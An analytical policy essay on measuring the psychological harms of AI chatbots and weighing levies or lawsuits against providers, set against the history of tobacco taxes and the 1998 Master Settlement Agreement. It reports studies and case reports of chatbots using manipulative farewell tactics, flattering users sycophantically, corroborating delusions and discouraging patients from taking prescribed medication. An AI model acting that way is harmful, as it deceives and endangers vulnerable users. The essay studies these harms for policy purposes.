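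Only users who announce that they are leaving can encounter these tactics. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 12% and 23% included a goodbye. If companion apps are similar, users would encounter one of the tactics in about 4% to 9% of conversations. More than half of very long conversations included a goodbye, so the figure for the most engaged users would be higher, at about one in five.

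For a legislature, this is better evidence of an internality than long hours alone. Someone who talks for four hours may simply like talking, whereas the app's reply to a goodbye works against the user's stated wish to leave. But the experiments measured extra time and messages, and did not follow people to see whether they became ill or isolated. A regulator could reasonably ban the tactics on this evidence, but could not calculate a levy from it. Providers also have some commercial reason to stop, because the tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and to think its maker legally liable.

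Sycophancy carries no such commercial penalty. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. That chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. In the version of the study *Science* published in 2026, Cheng and colleagues report that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

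The partner or colleague who does not get an apology may never have used the chatbot, so this too is partly an externality. However, each participant had only one conversation, about a fairly minor conflict. Participants reported what they intended to do, but nobody checked whether they apologized.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-term effects in 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Participants either had no assigned chatbot or talked every other day about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. Those with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD), but spent just as much time with other people. The researchers had preregistered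 satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say it understood them best. A provider that made its chatbot less sycophantic would probably lose some of these users, which strengthens the case for making every provider bear the cost at once.

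### Trials that found benefits

Chatbots can also relieve loneliness temporarily. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. When people used the companion daily for a week, the relief returned each time but did not build up. In a six-week university trial, students with a wellness chatbot reported better emotional well-being and less loneliness than students without it.

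*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot with a narrower therapeutic purpose, helping people reconsider their beliefs about a breakup in a single session, and reports a sustained reduction in distress. After the session, 62% of its users reported a sudden insight, compared with 19% of people who only answered survey questions. Users also gave it higher ratings, but this is weak evidence of benefit because people rate sycophantic answers highly too.

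These results are weak evidence about general assistants. A breakup chatbot deals with one problem, follows a procedure and then stops, whereas a general assistant will discuss anything for as long as the user likes. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional matters with a general-purpose model every weekday for a month had emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics. The researchers exclude chatbots trained for therapy from their conclusions. The comparison groups also matter, since students who receive a new app may feel better partly because they expect to, while students who receive nothing have no such expectation.

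The provider of a general assistant therefore cannot offset the harm it does with the good that someone else's therapy chatbot does.

### Why an average near zero can hide serious harm

None of these trials assigned people to a chatbot for more than six weeks, so they cannot show what happens to someone who confides in one for five years or to a child who grows up with one. The participants were adults or university students, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers give a depressed 14-year-old a chatbot designed to flatter. The products also change faster than the research. Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a model much smaller than the leading systems. They also found that models became steadily more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025, by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

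Rare events are even harder to study. If a chatbot caused a breakdown in one user in 10,000 each year, a four-week trial with 2,028 people would have about a one-in-64 chance of including a case. Researchers would need 130,000 people to expect one case in four weeks, and many more to distinguish it from breakdowns with other causes. Researchers also monitor participants' welfare, as Kirk and colleagues did, so a participant in trouble may get help that an ordinary user would not.

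Even fairly common harm can disappear in an average. Suppose a chatbot makes 10% of its users slightly less lonely, by 0.2 SD, makes 1% much lonelier, by 2 SD, and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is zero, but among 1.2 billion weekly users, 12 million would be much lonelier. A trial that gave the chatbot to 1,000 people would include about ten people harmed this way, and researchers would struggle to tell them from people who would have become lonelier anyway.

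A uniform charge equal to the average effect would then be zero, and the 12 million would get nothing from it. A legislature could instead set the charge high enough to pay for their care, but that would also discourage the 120 million users whom the chatbot helped. Charges that depend on design would do better if sycophancy or farewell tactics caused the serious cases, but the trials cannot establish that because they measured satisfaction, attachment and time spent. The number of serious cases also has to come from elsewhere, namely records of how people use chatbots and who becomes ill.

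## What usage data, surveys and clinical records show about the scale of harm

Providers hold the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, and in October 2025 OpenAI used its own records to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania (a period of extreme energy, little sleep and often grandiose ideas). It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

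The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies the percentages to ChatGPT's user base at the time, roughly 800 million people a week. This gives 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

### How OpenAI counted

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations, and asked outside clinicians to review them. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI then estimated how much of ChatGPT's traffic fits each guide. Some users fit more than one, so adding the three groups together would count those users more than once.

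A conversation can fit a guide without the user being ill. For example, a novelist might be drafting a manic character's monologue, or a woman might be pasting in her brother's messages to ask whether he is ill.

Even a very accurate system can produce more false alarms than real cases when a condition is rare. Suppose that 160,000 of the 800 million weekly users, or 0.02%, are psychotic or manic, and that the system detects 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users. It would flag 144,000 people correctly and about 400,000 wrongly. The total of 544,000 is close to OpenAI's estimate of 560,000, yet only about a quarter of those flagged would be ill. OpenAI acknowledges having to tolerate some false positives, but it did not publish its error rates. The system must also miss some people who are ill but write nothing unusual.

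OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly and that later measurements may not be comparable. Applying 0.07% to the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026 gives 840,000 people, but this assumes that the mix of users and the method of measurement have not changed. Other providers have published less. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that as of May 2026 Google had released no figure for how many Gemini users have conversations about suicide.

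The larger problem is that OpenAI counted distressed ChatGPT users regardless of what caused their distress. The count would include people who were distressed before they started using it, so it doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed.

### What users report

Surveys that follow the same people over time can show whether chatbot use comes before a decline in well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who reported talking to the chatbots intensively in the first survey tended to report the same in the second, and by then they used the chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more.

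Heavy use in the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being in the second. But people who were more involved with chatbots in the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The effect was small. Someone one standard deviation (SD) above average in intensity of use had 0.17 SD less in-person contact, which was associated with about 0.02 SD lower well-being.

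Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots replaced friends or whether people with fewer friends turned to chatbots. They also lost 63% of their participants. Those who returned had been less intensive users and less happy at the start, and statistical methods can only partly correct for this difference. Still, the result is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that in-person contact rose when they blocked access to chatbots. Together the two studies make it more likely that chatbots displace some human contact. Zhang and colleagues also cite a longitudinal study by Folk and Dunn (2026) among work linking companion chatbots with loneliness, problematic reliance or less offline contact.

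People can feel close to a chatbot and still be lonely. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 British and American adults who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. People in the closer groups felt much more cared for and connected, but the groups differed little in loneliness. About three-quarters of participants named a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, as their companion.

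*The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 20,847 American adults in which more frequent use of AI was associated with a 30% greater risk of moderate depression, though depression may have led people to use AI more. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, finds a similar correlation between dependent use and mental health symptoms.

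Posts on internet forums give more detail but are even less suited to estimating how common harm is. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They used a language model to find 8,207 exchanges between a user and a companion and to extract 10,852 harms and 11,245 benefits from them. They also used it to identify signs of addiction. When the companion acted as a coach, 25% of exchanges contained signs of disruption to daily life, such as trouble at work or in a relationship. Strong attachment was more common with romantic companions.

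The model's threshold for recording a harm was low. For example, one user sent a companion chatbot a picture of a burrito and reported blushing and being distracted at work afterwards. The model recorded one harm (the distraction) and two signs of addiction.

Reddit posts can reveal kinds of harm that no survey asked about, but people who post tend to be unusually involved or to have had an unusual experience. More than 60% of the posts came from the Replika community. The researchers filtered posts from the Character.AI community, keeping only those that other members had upvoted.

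### Psychiatric records and case reports

Psychiatric records cover people whom a clinician has examined, but they mention chatbots only when somebody raised the subject. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including likely misspellings, and read the notes they found. Chatbots appeared in the notes of only 126 patients. Chatbot use seemed to have made the illness of 38 of them worse, most often by strengthening delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The notes also showed 32 patients using chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

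The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the total, which matches OpenAI's percentage only by coincidence. The Danish figure covers almost three years instead of one week, includes only people already in psychiatric care, and depends on what staff wrote down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks the number of such notes rose over time partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots. He also believes many more cases went undetected. In an American survey of 12- to 21-year-olds that Kahlon and colleagues describe, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it.

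*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026) describes a similar search of records from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The search found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes related to AI. Three raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had used a chatbot, so a simple keyword count would have overstated the problem.

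Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were having their first psychotic episode. In 18 cases, the raters judged that the chatbot had mainly amplified the patient's existing condition. Most cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model the researchers consider more sycophantic. But ChatGPT's weekly users also rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures Mengesha and colleagues use, so cases would probably have become more common even if GPT-4o had been no more dangerous than its predecessor.

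Some case reports include the conversations themselves. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who went to an English emergency department after sleeping about five hours in six nights. He had taken a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and had then talked at length with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him that his brain was "finally unboxed" and suggested ways to publicize his revelations. It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic drug the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug, and doctors had to detain him. Shah and Morrin consider the recreational drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

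*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old already in treatment for a first psychotic episode. He spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which encouraged him to skip doses of his medication. His doctors switched him to long-acting injections and helped him cut down his chatbot use, and his delusions weakened over about three months. Because both changes happened together, nobody can say how much each one helped.

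A 2026 review that Kahlon and colleagues describe found 26 apparent cases of psychosis during heavy chatbot use. Because doctors tend to publish striking cases, this count reflects what doctors and journalists had noticed by then more than how many people were ill.

In February 2026 the second International AI Safety Report judged that there was no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental disorder. Later work has not overturned this judgment, but doctors can now read some of the chatbots' replies, and this has strengthened the narrower claim that a chatbot can reinforce the delusions of someone who is already ill and interfere with treatment. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) call the term provisional and think it equally plausible that already vulnerable people are drawn into intensive chatbot use, which then makes them worse.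 Kahlon and colleagues reported in August that it was still unclear whether chatbots can produce psychosis in people with no earlier vulnerability.

### The attributable share

The share of a harm attributable to chatbots is 1 − R₀/R₁, where R₁ is the rate of the harm among users and R₀ is the rate the same people would have had without the chatbot. If 10 in every 10,000 users have a psychotic episode in a year, and nine of them would have had one anyway, the share is 10%. Nobody can observe R₀, so researchers have to estimate it from people who use chatbots less or not at all.

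Heavy users may differ from other users in their risk of psychosis. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25, which used a questionnaire to identify those at elevated risk of psychosis. People at elevated risk were no more likely to have tried AI, but among those who had, 22% used it several times a day, compared with 10% of people at low risk. Between 13% and 31% of the people at elevated risk, depending on the question, reported exchanges or beliefs about AI that resembled delusions.

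This difference in use could make a harmless chatbot look dangerous. In the survey, people at elevated risk made up 47% of those who used AI several times a day and 26% of those who used it less. Suppose that each year 10 in 1,000 people at elevated risk and one in 1,000 at low risk have a psychotic episode, and that chatbots have no effect. The heavy users would have 5.2 episodes per 1,000 people and the lighter users 3.3. A researcher who used the lighter users' rate as R₀ would wrongly conclude that chatbots caused 37% of the heavy users' episodes.

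Researchers can adjust for risk factors they have measured, but the measurements have to be very accurate. An attributable share of 10% means chatbots raise the rate of psychosis by about 11%. A small remaining difference in family history, drug use or sleep could produce or hide an effect of that size.

Counting episodes also leaves out prolonged episodes, the harm that the clinical evidence supports best. If a chatbot persuades a patient to stop taking medication and an episode that would have lasted eight weeks lasts twelve, the chatbot has added four weeks of illness without causing a new episode. A cost estimate should include those four weeks and subtract any weeks saved when a chatbot persuades someone to see a doctor earlier.

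### A cost estimate and its range

Nobody has yet measured the share of psychotic episodes attributable to chatbots, so a cost estimate has to use several values. The figures here assume that all 560,000 people are having real episodes, and that each episode costs $50,000 in treatment, lost earnings and relatives' time. The $50,000 is an assumed round number, and the results scale in proportion to it. If chatbots account for none of the episodes, the cost is zero. If they account for 1%, or 5,600 episodes, it is $280 million, and if they account for 10%, or 56,000 episodes, it is $2.8 billion.

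These figures count people who show signs in a single week. Multiplying them by 52 to get a yearly figure would count someone who is ill for three months about 13 times. The number of different people in a year is 52 times the weekly count, divided by the average number of weeks each person shows signs. OpenAI has not published that average. The table shows yearly costs for three possible averages, assuming one episode per person.

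| Attributable share | The same people all year (560,000) | 10 weeks each (2.9 million) | New people every week (29.1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | $280 million | $1.5 billion | $14.6 billion |
| 10% | $2.8 billion | $14.6 billion | $146 billion |

Divided among 800 million weekly users, the cost ranges from nothing to $182 per user per year. The last column is hardly credible, because it implies that the equivalent of one in 27 users had a psychotic or manic episode every year. Without that column, the total estimate still ranges from zero to $14.6 billion. If only a quarter of the people flagged were ill, as in the earlier example, every figure would fall by three-quarters.

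The total also leaves out suicide, dependence, loneliness and every chatbot except ChatGPT, so the cost of psychological harm could exceed $14.6 billion. A legislature could not use these numbers to set a levy equal to the harm, but it could set one that would pay for a particular amount of treatment or research without knowing the attributable share.

### Data that would narrow the range

Airlines and drug regulators learn about rare harms partly from incident reports. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but they draw mainly on news stories, and their totals depend heavily on the method of counting. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many conversations in the United States in 2025 involved a user who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged these or failed to discourage them. They obtained very different answers:

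| Source | Count for 2025 |
|---|---|
| OECD incident monitor, individual cases without duplicates | 4 |
| AI Incident Database, as read by a language model | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Estimate by Mengesha and colleagues from OpenAI's percentages | 4 million |

Two general reports, one of them about OpenAI's own statistics, account for nearly all of the second figure. The estimate of 4 million is probably too high, because Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots replied badly from OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult test conversations. OpenAI says error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic. Bad replies also don't always cause injury.

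Trends may be more reliable than totals if the errors are similar each year. By the same method, the number of bad replies rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support tripled from 4 million to 12 million. The proportion with a bad reply fell from 60% to 33%. Chatbots may have become safer per conversation while doing more harm in total. A count of news stories would have shown only the increase in total harm.

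Incident databases can also overstate what a study found. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, lists the Danish research in its incident monitor. The entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), describes chatbot use as having "directly led to" worse mental health and suicides. The Danish researchers say their study does not document a direct causal relationship.

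Few laws require providers to report psychological harm. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only for systems it classes as high-risk and for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The California and New York laws apply to a handful of developers and require reports only of catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system, so a developer would not have to report one user's psychotic episode.

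Olisaeloka and colleagues want chatbot regulation to include adverse event reporting. A useful report would give the chatbot's version, the dates of the conversations and of the first symptoms, and other possible causes such as drugs. Even good reports would miss most loneliness and dependence. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and provider data for harm that is too diffuse or private for people to report.

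Provider logs linked to health records would help most in estimating the share of harm attributable to chatbots. Logs can show whether a patient was already delusional when the conversations began, and whether the chatbot challenged the delusion or elaborated on it. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment histories. Such a study can clarify the order of events, but if it includes only patients, it cannot show how many people had similar conversations and stayed well.

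A provider could help answer that by releasing a new model to a random half of its users first and letting researchers count psychiatric admissions in both halves. Suppose 10 million users consent to a link with their health records, and five in 10,000 are normally admitted with psychosis each year. The half with the old model would have about 2,500 admissions. If the new model raised the rate by a tenth, the other half would have 2,750, and the difference of 250 would be much larger than the 70 or so that chance typically produces. With only 1 million users, the difference would be 25, and chance would typically produce about 22. A 1% increase would be undetectable even among 10 million. The experiment could show whether one version is more dangerous than another, which a regulator would need to know to charge a higher levy on the more dangerous version. It would not show how much harm chatbots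 do compared with having none.

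## Tobacco: taxes, lawsuits and the 1998 settlement

When one American state raises its cigarette tax and its neighbour does not, researchers can compare what happens to smoking in the two states. Cigarette taxes have created many of these natural experiments, in which an event changes conditions for some people and not others. A chatbot provider would have to set up such a comparison deliberately. Tobacco companies have also faced decades of lawsuits, so the industry's history covers both levies and liability.

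### How researchers measure the effect of a tax

Suppose 20% of teenagers smoke in each of two states. One state raises its tax by $1 a pack, and its teenage smoking rate falls to 16%. The other keeps its tax the same, and its rate falls to 18%. Researchers subtract the second fall from the first and attribute the remaining two percentage points to the tax increase. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if smoking would have changed equally in both states without the increase. If the first state raised its tax because voters had turned against smoking, that change in opinion may explain part of the extra fall.

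Economists usually report the result as a price elasticity, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) puts the common estimate for cigarettes at about −0.4, so a 10% price rise would cut sales by about 4%. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch, 2009) gives a range of −0.4 to −0.7.

The effect of a tax also depends on how much of it reaches the shelf price. Viscusi and Hersch assume that all of it does. They calculate that a 40-cent charge on a pack costing about $2.18 raised the price by 18.4%, enough to cut sales by 7% to 13%. But manufacturers offset some of the increase by spending more on promotional allowances and price discounts. Measured in 2005 dollars, this spending rose from $3.4 billion in 1998 to $10.6 billion in 2005.

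Young people seem to respond more strongly to higher prices, perhaps because they have less money and many are not yet addicted. Viscusi and Hersch cite a study by Sloan and Trogdon, which found that the 1998 tobacco settlement, by raising prices and restricting advertising, reduced smoking rates by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and by 5% among older groups. *Exposure to Cigarette Taxes as a Teenager and the Persistence of Smoking* estimates that for every ten teenagers whom a tax deters from smoking, there are five or six fewer adult smokers later.

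Young people's response to taxes can also fade. The economist Rees describes research in which a $1 tax increase was associated with a fall of one to three percentage points in youth smoking between 1991 and 2013, but with little sign of an effect from 2007 onwards. Earlier measures may have deterred all but the teenagers who cared least about price. *Are E-Cigarette Taxes Losing their Bite?* finds that the effect of e-cigarette taxes on youth vaping has fallen by more than half since 2020.

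These elasticities are of little use for chatbots, because most users pay nothing and would see no price rise. The method is more useful, because if one state required a safeguard and its neighbour did not, researchers could compare psychiatric admissions in the two states. The comparison would not work if providers responded by changing their chatbots everywhere.

### What smokers cost other people

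A Pigouvian tax on a pack of cigarettes would equal the cost that smoking it imposes on others. *The Taxes of Sin* (Manning and Keeler, 1989) estimated this cost over smokers' lifetimes. Non-smokers subsidized smokers' medical care and group life insurance, but smokers subsidized non-smokers' pensions and nursing home care. The cigarette taxes of the time probably covered the net cost, while alcohol taxes covered only about half of the costs that drinkers imposed on others.

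Viscusi later reached a more extreme result. The table shows his estimates of what each pack costs others, in 1995 dollars, with future amounts discounted at 3% a year. Negative numbers are savings.

| Item | Cost to others per pack |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $0.58 |
| Lost taxes on earnings | $0.43 |
| Life insurance | $0.14 |
| Fires | $0.02 |
| Sick leave | $0.01 |
| Nursing home care | −$0.24 |
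| Pensions | −$1.26 |
| Total | −$0.32 |

By this calculation, each pack saved other people 32 cents, mainly because smokers died before collecting much of their pensions. Without the pension savings, each pack would have cost others 94 cents. The table also leaves out illness from second-hand smoke. Including it could bring the total to about zero, according to another of Viscusi's papers. Bulow and Klemperer cite a review whose best estimate was a cost of 33 cents a pack, still well below the cigarette taxes of the 1990s.

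When Mississippi sued the tobacco companies, it told the court that crediting them with the money saved by smokers' early deaths was "utterly repugnant to a civilized society". Anyone forecasting a pension fund's budget has to count these savings, but they are a poor measure of whether society gains, because the fund keeps money that smokers would have received had they lived longer.

A chatbot provider could seldom use this argument anyway. Many smokers die after paying taxes for most of a working life, but a 19-year-old who dies by suicide has paid almost none, and one who becomes too ill to work may need support for decades.

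The justified tax depends much more on whether smokers' own losses count than on the dispute over pensions. Bulow and Klemperer cite Hanson and Logue, who argued that smokers misjudge the damage to themselves and that correcting for this would take a tax of $7 or more a pack, about 20 times the 33-cent estimate. According to the Cato Institute, federal and state taxes came to 78 cents a pack in about 2001, so whether they were too high or far too low depends on whether smokers' harm to themselves is counted.

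### Why smokers lost and states collected

Smokers sued cigarette companies for decades, but by 1995 the industry had paid them no damages. A smoker had to prove that the company had acted wrongfully and that smoking had caused his own illness, and he had to overcome the argument that he had chosen to smoke. For lung cancer, causation was probably not the hardest part. If smokers get a disease at 20 times the rate of non-smokers and nothing else explains the difference, smoking accounts for 95% of smokers' cases, far above the more-likely-than-not threshold.

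In the mid-1990s, state attorneys general tried a different kind of claim. They sued for what their states had spent on smoking-related illness through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Tobacco companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke, and the states could use statistics about a whole population instead of proving what had made each patient ill. The Cato Institute's *Tobacco Extortion Round 3* attacks the states for avoiding the questions of personal choice and individual causation, and argues that an 18-year-old who chooses to smoke accepts the risk.

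The states still had to show wrongful conduct, such as deceptive advertising. But they calculated their claims from all the medical costs of smoking, although many people would have smoked even if the companies had been honest. If those costs would have been a fifth lower with honest companies, the deception caused only a fifth of them. A state that sued a chatbot provider for psychiatric costs would likewise have to estimate how many patients would have stayed well if the provider had made its chatbot more cautious.

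No court reached a verdict on the states' theory. Iowa's case was dismissed, Alabama never sued, and the other cases ended in settlements. Four states with advanced cases (Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota) settled first, for a total of $36.8 billion. Mississippi received more than it had asked for. The companies' share prices rose on signs of a general settlement because investors expected it to end the threat from lawsuits.

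### How the 1998 settlement worked

On November 23, 1998, the four largest cigarette companies reached the Master Settlement Agreement with the 46 states that had not already settled. Viscusi and Hersch put its value at $206 billion over the first 25 years. The earlier settlements with the other four states and about $7 billion for enforcement, education and a foundation bring the total to about $250 billion.

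For as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States, the companies make annual payments based on how many they sell, rather than a fixed sum for past harm. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* says that the payments rise by at least 3% a year for inflation and shrink when sales fall below their 1997 level. Between 2004 and 2007 they came to about 33 cents a pack, or 40 cents with the four separate settlements.

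Smokers paid most of the settlement's cost. By Bulow and Klemperer's figures, Americans bought about 24 billion packs in 1997 at about $1.90 each, and manufacturers made a profit of about 33 cents a pack. If the companies added the settlement's full cost of 40 cents a pack to the price and sales fell by 8%, they would sell 2 billion fewer packs and lose about $700 million in yearly profit. The states would collect about $8.8 billion a year, more than the industry's operating profit in 1997. For an earlier national deal, which failed in Congress, Bulow and Klemperer estimated that the companies would lose about $1 billion a year and governments would gain about $13 billion.

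The charge cost the companies little because they all raised prices together. A company that raised prices alone would have lost customers to its rivals. Bulow and Klemperer compare the earlier deal to collusion. New companies outside the agreement could still have undercut the signers, so the states passed laws that made non-signers pay the same amount per pack into a fund. This applied even to companies that had sold no cigarettes before 1998, though they might recover the money after 25 years by showing they had done nothing wrong.

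The settlement also lets the signers' payments fall if they lose market share to companies outside the agreement, as Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *The Non-Participating Manufacturers Adjustment And The Model Statute* describes. This clause led to long disputes, one of which tied up $550 million of New York's money for about a decade, according to CSP Daily News' *New York, Tobacco Cos. Settle MSA Disputes*.

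Viscusi and Hersch point out that the maker of a completely safe cigarette would still have to pay the charge. Like any flat levy, it does not reward a safer product. Bulow and Klemperer suggest that public health advocates should prefer a tax on tar and nicotine. But smokers can draw harder on a low-tar cigarette, which could undo part of the benefit.

The agreement also restricted marketing by banning cartoons, outdoor advertisements, branded merchandise, paid placement in films and any targeting of young people. Spending on several restricted forms of advertising fell sharply. Total marketing spending rose, but by 2005 price discounts and similar offers made up 93% of it.

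Because the companies accepted these limits by contract, they cannot challenge them on constitutional grounds, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *The Master Settlement Agreement*. An American law about what a chatbot may say could face a free-speech challenge, but a provider that had agreed in a settlement to stop its chatbot from making users feel guilty for leaving would find it harder to object on those grounds.

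Smoking among American high school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019, but not all of this fall was due to the settlement. All but five states raised their cigarette taxes between 1998 and 2008, 20 of them by at least $1 a pack, and many teenagers took up vaping. Sloan and Trogdon's estimate of a 13% reduction in smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds is a better guide to the settlement's effect.

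The agreement left smokers free to sue, so the companies did not get the relief from lawsuits that investors had expected. Some smokers began to win, and some won very large punitive damages, though appeal courts overturned some of the biggest awards. Viscusi and Hersch suggest several reasons. Minnesota's settlement had put internal company documents online, the states' lawyers had earned billions of dollars that could finance new cases, and jurors had become used to very large sums. A partial count put those lawyers' fees at $11 billion, about 4% of the $250 billion, whereas in ordinary accident cases legal and court costs may equal what victims receive.

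### Where the money went

The states could spend the money as they liked. The 46 states in the agreement received $52.6 billion between 2000 and 2005, including $16 billion from selling bonds to be repaid with future tobacco payments. Tobacco control received only 3.5% of the money. Almost a third went to health programs of all kinds, and most of the rest went to budget deficits and other purposes unrelated to smoking. Tennessee used its whole share to help balance its budget, and Kentucky set aside half of its share for economic assistance to tobacco farmers.

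Prevention spending seems to have reduced smoking in the states that paid for it. Viscusi and Hersch cite two studies of its effects. Farrelly, Pechacek and Chaloupka found that such spending reduced cigarette sales per person between 1981 and 2000, and Marlow attributed much of California's decline in sales since 1988 to its tobacco control program. States that spend heavily on prevention may also have voters who dislike smoking, so these estimates are less certain than those from a randomized trial. Still, they suggest that the states gave up a good opportunity to reduce smoking further.

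The bonds also gave the states a stake in the companies' survival. In 2003 Philip Morris lost a class action in Illinois worth about $10 billion, and it had to post a $12 billion bond to appeal. The value of the states' tobacco bonds fell by 20% because a bankrupt company could not have kept up its payments. Illinois's highest court later overturned the verdict. A government that borrowed against a chatbot levy would have a similar reason to worry about lawsuits that might bankrupt a provider.

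### Canada's settlement

In Canada, smokers won in court before the governments settled. In 2015, a Quebec court awarded about C$15 billion to some 100,000 current and former smokers. After an appeal court upheld the award in 2019, the Canadian units of three tobacco companies sought bankruptcy protection, according to Insurance Journal's *Canada Court Approves $23 Billion Settlement to End Big Tobacco Lawsuits* (2025).

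The smokers then had to share the companies' money with governments that were suing over health costs. Nine provinces and territories valued their claims at about C$280 billion (Consortium of Provinces and Territories, *Factum*, 2025). The final settlement is worth C$32.5 billion and took effect on August 29, 2025 (blog post *It's official!*, 2025). All the provinces and territories together receive C$24.7 billion (So, *Health groups highlight gaps in $32.5 billion settlement agreement with tobacco companies*, 2025). Even if the nine governments had received all of that, they would have recovered less than 9% of what they claimed. The Quebec smokers share a little over C$4 billion (CHCH, *Ontario court approves $32B tobacco settlement*), which is less than a third of their award.

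The companies hand over most of their cash at once and then most of their after-tax income for an estimated 20 years, as Insolvency Insider Canada explains. A charge on profit doesn't change which price earns the most, so it gives a company less reason to raise its price than a charge on each pack does. The owners therefore bear more of the cost than they did in the American settlement. But the provinces will receive their money sooner if Canadians keep buying cigarettes, and, according to So, health groups have urged them to strengthen tobacco control.

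### Where chatbots differ from cigarettes

A charge per pack works fairly well for tobacco because smoking more generally does more harm to the smoker. Chatbots have no equally good unit to charge for, because an hour of help with algebra is less dangerous than an hour a chatbot spends agreeing with a man who thinks strangers are following him.

The evidence that cigarettes cause disease is also much harder to explain by other differences between smokers and non-smokers. For a disease that smokers get at 20 times the rate of other people, 95% of smokers' cases are attributable to smoking. If hidden differences between the groups would have doubled smokers' rate anyway, that share would fall only to 90%. For heavy chatbot users, a much smaller hidden difference could account for all of a 10% share, so a state that sued over psychiatric costs today could not give a court a reliable figure for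 the costs chatbots caused.

Reducing smoking also reduces disease, and little is lost except smokers' enjoyment. A levy that reduced chatbot use by 10% might protect some vulnerable people, but it would also take tutoring, translation and companionship away from many others who were never at risk.

Chatbot providers would probably find it harder than cigarette companies did to pass a levy on to customers. Cigarette companies covered the settlement by raising prices, and all their customers were already paying. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI would have to absorb a charge on each user, earn more from advertising or subscriptions, or restrict the free service. A chatbot provider might therefore bear more of each dollar raised than a cigarette company did.

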